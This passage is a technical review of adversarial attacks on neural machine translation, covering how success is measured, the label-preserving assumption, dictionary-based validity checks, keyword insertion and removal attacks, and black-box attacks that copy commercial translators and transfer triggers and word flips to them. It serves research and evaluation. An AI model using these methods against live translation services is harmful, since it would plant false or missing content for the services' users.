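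Word counts and similarity scores can also rank attacks differently. In one black-box test on English-German translation, TransFool changed 17% of the tokens, while WSLS, an older word-replacing attack, changed 29%. But the WSLS sentences had slightly higher similarity, 0.86 against 0.84.

A very high similarity may only mean that the attack barely changed the text. Zogaj and colleagues at first rewarded their rewriting model more the closer the similarity came to 1, and the model learned to make only minimal edits. They then switched to a fixed reward for any similarity of at least 0.70.

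For perplexity, let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the language model gives to the *i*th of *n* tokens. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*ᵢ)

Perplexity is calculated without reference to the original sentence, so a fluent sentence with a completely different meaning can get an excellent score. It also depends on the kind of text. TransFool's altered sentences had an average perplexity of 182 on the English-French test set and 102 on the English-Chinese one. *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) reports worse similarity and perplexity on passages from books than on other texts. A fair comparison between two attacks therefore needs the same sentences and the same scoring models.

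### Measures of the damage to the output

The relative decrease in BLEU is the score before the attack minus the score after it, divided by the score before. If BLEU falls from 0.40 to 0.30, the relative decrease is 0.25. As with ROUGE, the main problem is that the reference is a translation of the original input, so a correct translation of the altered sentence about Quebec loses points.

The size of the decrease also depends on which score is used. TransFool lowered the BLEU of English-French translations by 57% on average, but the chrF of the same translations by only 23%. BLEU falls faster because a single wrong word in the middle of a sentence breaks up to ten matching runs of words: the word itself, two pairs, three triples and four runs of four.

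The version of COMET that Zogaj and colleagues use needs no reference translation, but it is a trained score, and an attack that succeeds against one trained score may fail against another. Zogaj and colleagues trained one model to lower the Sentinel score, which predicts translation difficulty from the source text alone. The Sentinel score fell from −1.56 to −2.01, which should mean harder text, but COMET rose from 0.63 to 0.66 instead of falling. Success against one trained score is therefore convincing only if a score that the attack did not optimise confirms it.

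Another check that needs no reference translation is to translate the output back into the source language. Sadrizadeh and colleagues did this for TransFool and compared the result with the input to the first translation. The BLEURT-20 similarity was 0.81 for the original sentences and 0.73 for the altered ones, so some of the damage was real. But the second translator can make mistakes too, and unusual sentences may cause more of them.

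### What an attack costs

The number of queries matters most to an attacker who has to send every attempt to someone else's system, but it's a poor measure of total effort. In a black-box test on English-French translation, TransFool sent the target 27 queries per sentence and WSLS sent 1,423, but TransFool's figure leaves out the gradient steps on the attacker's own model. TransFool was still much faster, taking 43 seconds to WSLS's 1,905.

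Ebrahimi and colleagues' gradient attack needed about 1,900 queries to remove a word from a German text's translation, while random edits needed about 7,800. But the running times were comparable because the gradient attack does more computation per query.

### Which attempts go into the average

Researchers can average similarity over all attempts or only the successful ones, and the choice can reverse a comparison between attacks. Sadrizadeh and colleagues report both averages for TransFool. These are the English-French results against Marian. "Neighbour swaps" is the simpler attack mentioned above, and Seq2Sick has been adapted to reduce translation quality.

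| Attack | Success rate | Similarity, all attempts | Similarity, successes | Perplexity, all attempts | Perplexity, successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFool | 69% | 0.85 | 0.83 | 182 | 230 |
| Neighbour swaps | 37% | 0.82 | 0.76 | 390 | 747 |
| Seq2Sick | 27% | 0.75 | 0.56 | 175 | 649 |

Averaging over all attempts favours an attack that often fails and leaves the sentence nearly unchanged. Seq2Sick appears to write the most fluent sentences of the three attacks when all attempts are counted, but its perplexity is almost three times TransFool's when only successful attempts are counted. Its failed attempts must have had an average similarity of about 0.82 to raise its average over all attempts to 0.75.

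Averaging over successes avoids this, but it makes attacks that succeed only on easy sentences look better than they are, as probably happened with "Krieg" in the 2023 keyword study by Sadrizadeh and colleagues. Ebrahimi and colleagues use both methods, averaging the number of changed letters over successes and the number of queries over all attempts.

Wu and colleagues made their human ratings fairer by drawing 100 sentences from those that all the attacks had altered successfully, so every attack was rated on the same sentences. However, such a sample contains only sentences on which even the weakest attack works. Another option, which the TransFool paper also uses, is to count an attack as successful only if it reaches its goal and keeps similarity above a set minimum. Attacks can then be compared by plotting their success rates for a range of minimums, without averaging similarity.

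### One rule for both sides

Michel and colleagues propose a way to weigh the two sides against each other in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. Let *x* be the original input, *x*′ the altered input and *y* the reference, and let *m* and *m*′ be the translations of *x* and *x*′. With a similarity score *s* between 0 and 1, the relative decrease in target quality is

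*d* = (*s*(*y*, *m*) − *s*(*y*, *m*′)) / *s*(*y*, *m*)

or zero if the translation did not get worse. The attack counts as successful if

*s*(*x*, *x*′) + *d* > 1

This is the same as *d* > 1 − *s*(*x*, *x*′), so the output must lose a larger share of its score than the input.

Suppose an attack lowers the output's chrF from 0.60 to 0.42, a relative decrease of 0.18/0.60 = 0.30. If the altered input has a chrF of 0.85 against the original input, the two values sum to 1.15 and the attack counts as successful. If the input's chrF is only 0.60, the sum is 0.90 and the attack does not count, although it did the same damage to the output.

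Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both numbers and using the sum only when a single figure is needed. They use a relative decrease so that strong and weak translators can be compared. A translator whose score drops from 0.40 to 0.28 has also lost 30%.

They tried the rule on three untargeted attacks, each of which changed up to three words. The unconstrained attack could use any word in the vocabulary. The second could use only the ten nearest neighbours of the original word in the embedding space, and the third only swapped letters within a word. Here are the averages for a French-English LSTM with a vocabulary of whole words:

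| Attack | Source chrF | Relative decrease in chrF | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| Letter swaps | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

The unconstrained attack did the most damage to the translations, but it damaged the inputs about as much. In one example, it changed "Pourquoi faire cela ?" (Why do this?) to "construisant faire cela ?", which begins with the French for "building" and makes no sense. Swapping letters gave "Puorquoi", which a French reader will understand. Michel and colleagues ran the attacks on twelve translators, covering three language pairs, two architectures and two kinds of vocabulary. Letter swaps averaged more than 1 on all twelve translators, while the unconstrained attack did so on one and the nearest-neighbour attack on none.

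### How well the scores agree with people

Before relying on chrF, Michel and colleagues compared it and two other automatic scores, BLEU and METEOR, with human judgement. METEOR matches words between two sentences, including synonyms and different forms of a word, and needs separate dictionaries for each language.

They collected 900 pairs of original and altered French inputs, 300 from each attack. They also paired English references with translations of 900 altered inputs and 300 original ones. Two people rated each pair from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (same meaning and well-formed), and a third settled any disagreement. The table gives the correlation of each score with these ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

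| Pairs | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French inputs, all | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| Unconstrained | 0.274 | 0.572 | 0.599 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.534 | 0.584 | 0.606 |
| Letter swaps | 0.274 | 0.319 | 0.383 |
| English outputs, all | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

chrF came out best everywhere, although its lead over METEOR on the English outputs was not statistically significant. Even so, a correlation of 0.586 means that chrF accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings (0.586² = 0.34). It can help to compare large groups of sentences, but it can't settle whether a particular sentence kept its meaning.

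On unconstrained word replacements, BLEU's correlation with human judgement was less than half that of chrF. This casts doubt on the early keyword attacks, because Cheng and colleagues relied on BLEU to show that their altered inputs were close to the originals.

chrF was least reliable on letter swaps, the attack with the best sums. (Ratings may vary less within one type of attack, which would lower the correlation by itself.) Swapping two letters leaves most character runs intact, so chrF is bound to be generous to this attack. Michel and colleagues acknowledge the problem. By METEOR, nearest neighbours preserved the source better than letter swaps did for Czech and German, though not for French.

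They also report that 90% of the French pairs rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 0.78. But a pair above 0.78 can still differ in meaning, since changing "safe" to "unsafe" in a long sentence would leave chrF far above that level.

The choice of score can decide whether an attack passes the rule. TransFool's average relative decrease in chrF was 0.23 on English-French. Adding this to the similarity score for its inputs gives 1.08 with the Universal Sentence Encoder, 1.18 with BERTScore and 0.88 with BLEURT-20. A threshold of 1 therefore has a clear meaning only if researchers use the same score for the input and the output, as Michel and colleagues do.

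Human ratings need scrutiny too. For TransFool, two volunteers rated each sentence from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only sentences whose two scores were less than 30 points apart. This removes the hardest cases and makes the remaining ratings look more certain than they are. The altered sentences averaged 67.8 for similarity, a score defined in the rating instructions as roughly equivalent with some differences in detail. Wu and colleagues instead asked whether the altered sentence was meaningful, which doesn't measure whether it kept the original meaning.

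### Why the rule fails for keywords

The rule suits attacks that try to ruin a whole translation, but a keyword attack can do serious harm while hardly changing the output score. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, the attacked translation says that the police arrest the protesters instead of helping them. Replacing "hilft" with "verhaftet" leaves a chrF of 0.88 between the two German sentences, so if the first translation matched the reference exactly, the relative decrease is only 0.12.

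If the attacker's changes left the English input with a chrF of 0.80, the sum would be 0.92 and the attack would not count. If the attack had also garbled the second half of the translation, lowering the whole translation's chrF to 0.70, the sum would be 1.10 and the attack would count. Yet the garbled translation is less dangerous, because a reader can see that something went wrong.

The relative decrease in BLEU has the same weakness, which is why it was only 20% when Sadrizadeh and colleagues inserted "guerre".

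Michel and colleagues foresaw this difficulty. For keyword attacks, they suggest changing the target score to reflect whether the keyword is present in the output, and the source score to reflect whether its translation is absent from the input, but they give no formula. The simplest version would set *d* to 1 if the keyword appears in the output, and the source similarity to 0 if the altered input contains a translation of the keyword. Typing "arrests" into the sentence to get "verhaftet" would then score 0 + 1 = 1, which is not above the threshold. Getting "verhaftet" without any such word would always count as a success, however much the rest of the input had changed, so researchers would still have to set a separate limit on the change. Wu and colleagues' dictionary check is a practical way to tell whether the input contains the keyword's translation.

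### Closeness to the eye

None of these scores measures whether a reader would notice the change at a glance. *Vision-fused Attack*, an untargeted attack on translation from Chinese and Japanese, focuses on this question. Many Chinese characters look almost the same but have unrelated meanings, such as 未 (not yet) and 末 (end).

1. It translates the reference back into the source language to get additional versions of the sentence, and keeps those close in meaning to the original.
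2. A language model ranks the words by importance.
3. For each character, the program looks for others that share a component with it or have a similar picture.
4. It replaces at most one character per word and at most 20% of all characters.
5. It turns the old and new sentences into pictures and rejects the new one if they look too different.

To measure the result, the researchers use SSIM, a score that compares two pictures in small windows. For windows *a* and *b*, it is

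SSIM = (2*μ*ₐ*μ*_b + *c*₁)(2*σ*ₐ_b + *c*₂) / ((*μ*ₐ² + *μ*_b² + *c*₁)(*σ*ₐ² + *σ*_b² + *c*₂))

where *μ* is the average brightness of a window, *σ*² its variance, *σ*ₐ_b the covariance of the two windows, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical pictures score 1. On a Chinese-English news test set, the attack reached an average SSIM of 0.95. Four of the attacks compared with it scored between 0.72 and 0.84, which is still high, probably because pictures of text share a lot of white background.

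Visual similarity is a poor guide to similarity in meaning, because a synonym can look entirely different and a look-alike character can turn a sentence into nonsense. SSIM has the same averaging problem as the other scores. On Japanese, Seq2Sick had a slightly higher SSIM than the vision-fused attack (0.862 to 0.859), but it succeeded on only 3% of the sentences because it left most of the text unchanged.

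The researchers also showed 105 people 20 successful examples from each of six attacks. The participants knew that the texts had been changed, and picked the ones in which the changes did not affect their understanding. They then compared these with the originals and picked the ones that kept the same meaning. *Vision-fused Attack* adds the two counts, which counts many texts twice, and its own attack scores clearly highest on this total. But on understanding alone it came second to DRTT, which averaged 9.76 texts out of 20. On average, the changes therefore affected participants' understanding of more than half of the vision-fused examples, despite the high SSIM.

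### What a complete report of a keyword attack should state

A reader can judge how serious a keyword attack is only if the researchers report the following:

- how they chose the keywords, whether inflected forms and compounds count as matches, and which inputs they left out because the output already contained the keyword
- the number of attempts and successes for each number of keywords, with the limits on edits and running time
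- how often the keyword appears after random edits, and after simply typing it or its translation into the input
- how many successful inputs contain a word with the keyword's meaning
- the number of words changed and the length of the inputs, along with chrF and at least one measure of meaning, with the exact model named
- these scores for all attempts, for successes, and for the sentences on which every compared attack succeeded
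- what happened to the rest of the output, as a separate result with no bearing on success
- ratings by people who saw the *altered* input and judged whether the keyword was an error, with the number of raters and how far they agreed
- queries, gradient steps and running time, including those spent on failed attempts
- a random sample of successful examples, printed in full

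## How many reported successes are real errors?

Suppose an attacker wants 睡觉, the Chinese word for "sleeping", to appear in the translation of an English sentence that has nothing to do with sleep. If the attack inserts "sleeping" into the English sentence and 睡觉 appears in the Chinese one, the model has translated the word correctly, but the usual rule still counts the attack as a success. Wu and colleagues base their objection to targeted attacks on this example, and they found that 44% of Seq2Sick's successes were of this kind.

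### The label-preserving assumption

The usual rule for counting errors comes from image classification. A photo of a cat with a little noise added is still a photo of a cat, so any label other than "cat" is an error. In tests of translation models, researchers compare the output for the altered sentence with a human translation of the original, which serves as the label. This assumes that the altered sentence still means the same as the original. Wu and colleagues call this the label-preserving assumption.

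Let *r* be the reference translation of the original sentence, *y*′ the translation of the altered sentence, and *w* the target word. There are two kinds of attack:

- An insertion attack picks a *w* that is not in *r*, and succeeds if *w* appears in *y*′.
- A removal attack picks a *w* that is in *r*, and succeeds if *w* does not appear in *y*′.

Neither condition depends on the meaning of the altered sentence, so the attack may change any input word, including the one that determines whether *w* belongs in the translation. In Wu and colleagues' removal example, the target word is 工作 (work). The attack replaces "working" with "slept" in the English, and 工作 correctly disappears from the Chinese.

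A gradient search is likely to find such edits because few changes raise the logit of 睡觉 as much as adding an English word for sleep, and few lower the logit of 工作 as much as deleting "working".

The assumption can also hide real errors. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, report that in October 2020 Google Translate gave the same Chinese translation for "John Biden just win the election" and for the same sentence with "lost". The second translation means the opposite of its source, but comparing it with the original reference would show no damage. In another of their examples, the altered Chinese sentence attributes the progress of several countries to high-level leadership instead of new technology. The English translation reflects this change, yet its BLEU score against the original reference falls from 39.20 to 2.86.

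Altering an input can change its meaning, so an output is a real error if it is wrong for the *altered* input. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace, Stern and Song, 2020) gives an example in which someone complains that it is over 100°F. Changing the figure to 102°F made Google's German translation give the temperature as 22°C. The correct conversion is about 39°C, so the translation is wrong even though the source changed too.

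### The dictionary check

To find out how often the assumption fails, Wu and colleagues trained an English-Chinese Transformer on 31 million sentence pairs. They attacked it on the 1,418 English news sentences of the WMT20 test set, with one target word per sentence, and used four attacks:

- Seq2Sick, for insertion.
- Targeted Flips, an attack by Wallace and colleagues that replaces input tokens to turn one output word into another. It counted here as a removal attack.
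- WTextFooler, a word-replacing attack adapted from text classifiers, for both goals.
- Random replacement of 30% of the input tokens, for both goals.

They then looked up the target word of each successful attack in a Chinese-English dictionary. They called an insertion invalid if the altered sentence contained one of the word's English translations and the original contained none. They called a removal invalid if the original contained such a translation and the altered sentence contained none. The last column of the table gives the success rate without the invalid cases.

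| Goal | Attack | Success | Invalid share of successes | Success without invalid cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | WTextFooler | 0.85% | 25.00% | 0.6% |
| | Seq2Sick | 59.17% | 44.22% | 33.0% |
| Removal | Random replacement | 53.89% | 64.05% | 19.4% |
| | WTextFooler | 84.64% | 60.84% | 33.1% |
| | Targeted Flips | 45.59% | 67.71% | 14.7% |

Seq2Sick's success rate of 59.17% corresponds to 839 of the 1,418 sentences. Of these successes, 371 were invalid, which leaves 468, or 33% of all sentences. For Targeted Flips, 67.71% of the successes were invalid, so the rate falls from 45.59% to 14.7%. For each of the three removal attacks, more than 60% of the successes were invalid.

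Random replacement has no row under insertion because it never got the target word into the translation. The target word evidently doesn't appear by accident, so Seq2Sick's search does help to insert it.

For removal, by contrast, random replacement succeeded on more than half of the sentences and did better than Targeted Flips, even after the correction. It also changed far more words. In a later test on the same translator, Targeted Flips changed only about 7% of the tokens. Random replacement did well mainly because it often hits the source word itself. Replacing 30% of the tokens at random gives a 30% chance of hitting a source word that consists of one token, and a 51% chance of hitting at least part of one that consists of two. The invalid cases make up 34.5% of all sentences (53.89% × 64.05%), about what one would expect if the program often overwrote that word.

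Some of the remaining successes may not be due to the attack either. The target word comes from the human reference, and Wu and colleagues don't say whether they checked that the translation model used this word before the attack. If the model had used a synonym from the start, the word would be missing regardless of the attack.

### How reliable is the dictionary?

The dictionary is Huang and Graff (2002), *Chinese-English Translation Lexicon Version 3.0*. It has 54,170 Chinese headwords, each with one or more short English glosses, such as "Chinese language" and "Chinese". Because of its age, it has no entry for "Brexit". The check also compares words rather than meanings.

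For insertion, the dictionary will miss many invalid cases. If the entry for 睡觉 has "sleep" but not "doze", an attack that adds "dozing" passes as a real success. Seq2Sick's attacks on summarisers used such near-synonyms, for instance "detectives" to get "police". Wu and colleagues also don't say whether the program recognises "sleeping" and "slept" as forms of "sleep". If the target word has no entry, the attack can never be marked invalid. The check also can't detect a case like "programme de sauvetage", where the translator switched to an equally good word and the attack had added nothing related to it.

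The check can also reject real errors. For example, an attack might add "spring", meaning the season, and the model might translate it as the Chinese word for a metal coil. The translation is wrong, but the check rejects the case as invalid because the dictionary lists "spring" as a translation of that Chinese word.

In removal attacks, by contrast, a synonym missing from the dictionary can make the check reject a real error. Suppose the attack replaces "car" with "automobile", the dictionary has only "car", and the translator leaves the vehicle out. The translation is wrong, but the check rejects the case because "car" is no longer in the source.

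These mistakes partly cancel out. For insertion, the missed cases are probably more common than the wrongly rejected ones, because the search tends towards words related to the target. So the true share of errors in Seq2Sick's run was probably below 33%.

People could judge this better than a dictionary. For text classifiers, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) asked participants to label altered texts and compared their answers with the original labels. For translation, bilingual readers would have to decide whether the target word is a mistranslation of the altered sentence. Wu and colleagues did not include such a test.

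### Translating back as an alternative

Zhang and colleagues had raised much the same objection in 2021, about attacks that only try to make a translation worse. They pointed out that even replacing a word with a synonym can change what the correct translation is, and that nobody has a human translation of every altered sentence. Their solution is to translate the output back into the source language, as in the TransFool tests. If *x̂* is what comes back for the original sentence *x*, *x̂*′ is what comes back for the altered sentence *x*′, and *S* is the BLEU score between two sentences, the effect of the attack is

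*E* = *S*(*x*, *x̂*) − *S*(*x*′, *x̂*′)

A faithful translation of a changed sentence should score well when it is translated back, unless the second translator makes a mistake. *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a Chinese sentence in which "huge" was changed to "light". The English translation was good, but the translation back into Chinese was poor, and the error was attributed to the first translator.

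They add a second round trip that starts from the target language. Let *y* be the reference, *y*′ the translation of the altered sentence, and *ŷ* and *ŷ*′ the results of translating these into the source language and back again. An altered sentence counts as a real adversarial example only if

(*S*(*x*, *x̂*) − *S*(*x*′, *x̂*′)) / *S*(*x*, *x̂*) > *β*

and

(*S*(*y*, *ŷ*) − *S*(*y*′, *ŷ*′)) / *S*(*y*, *ŷ*) < *γ*

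If *y*′ changes little in its own round trip, the backward translator probably translated it well, so the loss in the first round trip must come from the translator under attack.

The method isn't precise enough to judge single keywords. Suppose a translator wrongly renders "helps" as "verhaftet" in the sentence "policeman helps protesters to keep the assembly in order", and the backward translator then produces "arrests". The BLEU score between the two English sentences is 0.75, so if the original sentence came back intact, the relative loss is 0.25. Lai and colleagues set *β* to 0.5 for English-German, which would miss this error. Their Chinese-English setting of 0.01 would catch it, but would also flag a harmless rewording.

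Another option is to subtract the damage to the source. *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation Using Paraphrase* (Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues, 2022) does this with the rule of Michel and colleagues, which counts an attack as successful only if it damages the translation more than the input. The paper uses the same 1,418 English sentences and TextAttack's greedy version of Seq2Sick, which tries to change the whole output. Only 30% of the attacks passed when the program could consult the human reference, and 34% when it could not. In all other cases, the attack had damaged the English more than the translation. The similarity to the corrected 33% for keyword insertion is probably a coincidence, because the attack and the test are so different.

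Merkhofer and colleagues also found that chrF scores in different languages are not comparable. One pair of English sentences about security at an Afghan election had a chrF of 0.61, but their Chinese translations had a chrF of 0.13. The team therefore converted all scores to an English-equivalent scale. Seq2Sick appeared to succeed overall against two of the eight translators without the conversion, but against only one with it.

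Their own attack replaces words and phrases using a database of 2.3 million paraphrases. It passed the rule on about two thirds of the sentences. This is better evidence of real damage because the edits preserve more of the meaning, but some of the measured damage may not be real. A correct translation of a paraphrased source can use different words from the reference, which lowers its chrF score.

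In *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023) found that the output changed in direct proportion to the change in the input, and they take this as evidence of robustness. A model that correctly translates the altered input would show this pattern, but so could one that makes a few more mistakes with every edit.

### Protecting the source word

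Wu and colleagues propose testing translation models under the rules of their own removal attack, TWGA. The attack must keep the target word in the source sentence and remove all of its dictionary translations from the output. The rule covers all the translations because a change of context can change which one is correct. "Working", for example, can be 工作 (doing a job) or 作用 (having an effect). The altered sentence must also be fluent and meaningful, since a word in a meaningless sentence may have no correct translation. The test needs no human reference translations, so researchers can run it on any collection of English sentences.

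They chose up to three nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs from each WMT20 sentence. They kept only dictionary words for which the translator had originally produced one of the listed translations. This left 2,263 of at most 4,254 sentence-word pairs for the Transformer.

Some sentences may have had fewer than three suitable words, but a decent translator is unlikely to have got most of the other missing words wrong. More likely, it often used good Chinese words that aren't in the dictionary. The LSTM in the same study supports this, because it kept slightly more combinations (2,311) even though its translations scored clearly worse on BLEU.

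### How TWGA removes a translation

TWGA (Targeted Word Gradient adversarial Attack) uses the Gumbel-softmax method to find replacement tokens. Each row in its table of scores starts with a positive score for the original token and zeros for all others, and the rows for the target word stay fixed. A replacement must match the original token in capitalisation and in whether it is a piece of a longer word. The search minimises a loss for the target word plus a language-model penalty for unnatural text.

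Let *H* be the set of tokens that make up the dictionary's translations of the target word. If *z*(*h*) is the logit of token *h* at one output position, the loss there is

*L* = Σ_{*h* in *H*} max{0, *z*(*h*) − max_{*t* not in *H*} *z*(*t*) + *μ*}

The term for a token is zero once the best token outside *H* leads it by at least the margin *μ*. Suppose *H* has two tokens, with logits of 6.0 and 3.5, the best other token has 5.2, and *μ* is 1. The first term is 6.0 − 5.2 + 1 = 1.8. The second would be −0.7, so it counts as zero. The search therefore tries to lower the first token's logit relative to the best other token's until it trails by 1. The program adds up the losses for all output positions and divides by the number of translations, so that the loss for a word with many translations doesn't outweigh the penalty for unnatural text.

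The loss penalises only translations in the dictionary. The highest-scoring token outside *H* may well be a synonym that the dictionary lacks, and the search can then succeed just by pushing the translator towards that synonym.

### Results with the source word protected

Wu and colleagues ran all the attacks under the new rules. They also ran a larger test on English sentences from ParaCrawl, a collection of web texts, which gave 53,834 sentence-word pairs. The table shows the results for the Transformer.

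| Attack | WMT20: success | WMT20: tokens changed | ParaCrawl: success | ParaCrawl: tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 10.60% | 32.05% | 8.24% | 34.19% |
| WTextFooler | 32.79% | 7.82% | – | – |
| Targeted Flips | 34.47% | 6.85% | – | – |
| Seq2Sick, reversed | 47.19% | 14.62% | 42.44% | 26.18% |
| TWGA | 72.91% | 12.15% | 57.87% | 13.76% |

Random replacement removed the target word from 53.89% of translations under the old rules, but from only 10.60% when the source word was protected. WTextFooler's rate fell from 84.64% to 32.79%. The new test therefore separates a real search from random damage much better.

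Targeted Flips changed less. Its success rate was 45.59% under the old rules, 14.7% without the invalid cases and 34.47% under the new rules. The attack often deletes the source word when the rules allow it. The test sentences and target words were not exactly the same, but the rate probably rose from 14.7% to 34.47% because the attack can succeed in another way on some of the same sentences when deletion is forbidden. Similarly, the corrected 33% for Seq2Sick comes from one run in which the attack could add the keyword's translation. If that were forbidden, the search might find real errors for some of the sentences that the correction discards.

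TWGA was less successful on ParaCrawl than on WMT20. ParaCrawl sentences are shorter, averaging 23 tokens instead of 36, so there are fewer surrounding words to change.

The human ratings of 100 WMT20 sentences show how often each attack kept the sentence meaningful.

| Attack | Meaningless | Mediocre | Meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTextFooler | 13% | 57% | 30% |
| Targeted Flips | 8% | 66% | 26% |
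| Seq2Sick, reversed | 16% | 63% | 21% |
| TWGA | 6% | 60% | 34% |

Wu and colleagues require sentences to be fluent and meaningful, but only 34% of TWGA's sentences got the top rating. They stress that 94% were not meaningless. If these shares held for all of TWGA's successes, its success rate of 72.91% would fall to about 25% counting only the top-rated sentences, or about 69% counting all but the meaningless ones. The raters did not judge the unaltered sentences, so we don't know how many they would have called mediocre. They also rated only the English, and nobody checked whether the Chinese translations of the target words were wrong.

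### Inserting a chosen word without changing the source meaning

The new test measures whether an attack makes a translation model lose a correct word. Losing "arrests", for example, may leave a gap or a harmless synonym. The test doesn't measure whether an attacker can make the model write a particular wrong word, which is how a keyword attack is supposed to put a specific false statement in the text.

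Wallace and colleagues had already taken a step towards a valid insertion test in 2020. Their Targeted Flips attack tries to turn a word in the German output into its antonym. They noticed that the attack could do this by putting the antonym's translation into the English input. To prevent this, they barred the target word from the input, along with its synonyms from the English and German WordNet databases. Against models trained to imitate commercial translators, the attack still succeeded on 77% to 88% of 200 sentences, changing 10% to 13% of the tokens.

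These success rates are much higher than Seq2Sick's corrected 33%, but antonyms are easier targets than random words because they usually fit into the same place in a sentence. The safeguard also restricts only which words the attack may add, not which it may replace. If the attack changed "happy" to "miserable" and WordNet didn't list "miserable" as a synonym of "sad", the German word for "sad" would be a reasonable translation. The high share of invalid removals for Targeted Flips in the dictionary check (67.71%) suggests that the attack often changes the source word.

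A complete test would protect the source word, bar the keyword's translations and synonyms from the input, and have bilingual readers check the results. No published study seems to have done all three for written text. The 2023 attack by Sadrizadeh and colleagues succeeded with "guerre" on over 99% of sentences, but Wu and colleagues did not run the dictionary check on it, so we don't know how many of those successes were correct translations of a sentence that now mentioned war.

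The closest later experiment is on speech. The attacks in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* add a small disturbance to a recording to make the translator produce a chosen meaning. As with images, an attacker can change a recording slightly everywhere without changing the words a listener hears. If those words stay the same, the original translation remains correct and the label-preserving assumption holds. The attack worked for every target language tested on Seamless, a multilingual translation model. Its success depended on the target language but hardly at all on the language of the recording, which the researchers attribute to Seamless representing meaning independently of the input language.

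## Can it be done without access to the model?

An attacker who can only submit text can make a translation worse, but forcing a particular word into it is much harder. The best evidence that it can be done comes from Wallace and colleagues, who in 2020 forced chosen words into translations by Google, Bing and Systran in a minority of attempts.

Gradient attacks such as Seq2Sick need the model's logits, weights and embeddings, so they can't run directly against an online translator, which returns only the finished translation.

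Without logits, the attacker also can't tell whether an attempt came close. Suppose one edit leaves the keyword's logit 0.6 below the top word's and another leaves it 5.3 below. An attacker who could see the logits would build on the first edit, but the translations alone reveal only that the keyword is missing from both. Merely making a translation worse is easier, because a score such as BLEU can fall a little with each edit, which lets the attacker track progress.

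Attackers without access to the model either compute gradients on another model and hope the result carries over, or try many inputs on the real system and keep what works.

### Copying a commercial translator

Wallace and colleagues copied a translation service by sending it many sentences and training their own model on the translations it returned. They didn't need the service's training data or its output probabilities.

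The researchers practised on their own translation models. One was a German-English Transformer trained on TED talks, with a BLEU score of 34.6 out of 100. A copy with the same design, trained on the same German sentences, scored 34.4. Another copy used a different kind of network and was trained on three times as much data, taken from the European Parliament. It still scored 33.8.

Two translators can have the same BLEU score and make different mistakes, so the researchers also used BLEU to measure how closely each copy's translations matched the original model's. The closest copy scored 69.7, and the one with a different network and different data scored 63.2. Two Transformers trained on the same human translations from different random starting points scored 62.1 against each other, so the less similar copy was hardly closer to the original model than an independently trained translator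 would have been.

For the commercial services, they submitted about 4.5 million English sentences and trained a larger Transformer on the German translations. The table gives BLEU scores on news and TED talks, and the overlap between each copy's translations and its service's on the news texts.

| Service | News: service | News: copy | TED: service | TED: copy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
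| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 31.1 | 65.6 |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 32.0 | 67.7 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 31.4 | 69.0 |

After training on about two million sentences, a copy of Google's Nepali-English translator scored 22.0 BLEU, compared with 22.1 for Google's own system. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the data for an English-German copy cost as little as $10.

### From the copy to the live service

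The attacker has the copy's weights, so they can use gradients again. Wallace and colleagues used the gradient to estimate how much each replacement would change the loss, as Ebrahimi and colleagues had done for letters, and picked the 50 most promising tokens at each position. They tried them all on the copy, kept the best one and repeated the process. Testing only the top candidate worked badly because the estimate is rough.

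They built four kinds of attack in this way:

- A targeted flip changes a few input tokens so that one German word turns into another, in these tests its antonym.
- Malicious nonsense starts from a threatening or vulgar sentence and scrambles it until it is gibberish, while the translation stays the same.
- A universal trigger is a phrase that ruins the translation of whatever text it follows.
- A suffix dropper is a phrase that makes the translator leave out both the phrase and everything after it.

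Wallace and colleagues tested the flip and nonsense attacks on 200 sentences per service. The last column is the product of the two rates, which gives the share of all sentences on which the attack worked on the live service.

| Attack | Service | Success on the copy | Share of these that carried over | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted flip | Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 19% |
| | Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 10% |
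| | Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 18% |
| Malicious nonsense | Google | 88.0% | 17.5% | 15% |
| | Bing | 90.5% | 14.5% | 13% |
| | Systran | 91.0% | 11.0% | 10% |

So most flips that fooled a copy did not fool the service. An attacker with many sentences to choose from could tolerate this failure rate, since he can check each one with a single request, but an attacker who needs a particular sentence to work would usually fail. How closely a copy matched its service doesn't explain why flips carried over more often to some services than to others. Bing's copy overlapped with its service more than Google's did, yet flips carried over to Bing only about half as often.

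Some of the flips that carried over may also be correct translations, since the attack could change the source word, and any good translator would then change the German too. These flips should carry over more easily than real errors, so they may make up a larger share of the successes on the live services than on the copies, though nobody seems to have checked this.

The phrases meant to work with any text did better, although the researchers tested each on only one service. When they appended a seven-token trigger, Systran's translations had a BLEU score of 5.46 against its translations of the unaltered sentences, compared with about 60 for random phrases of the same length. Another phrase made Bing drop both the phrase and the text after it in 76 of 100 cases. The search for such a phrase averages the gradient over many sentences, which probably makes it less dependent on quirks of the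 copy.

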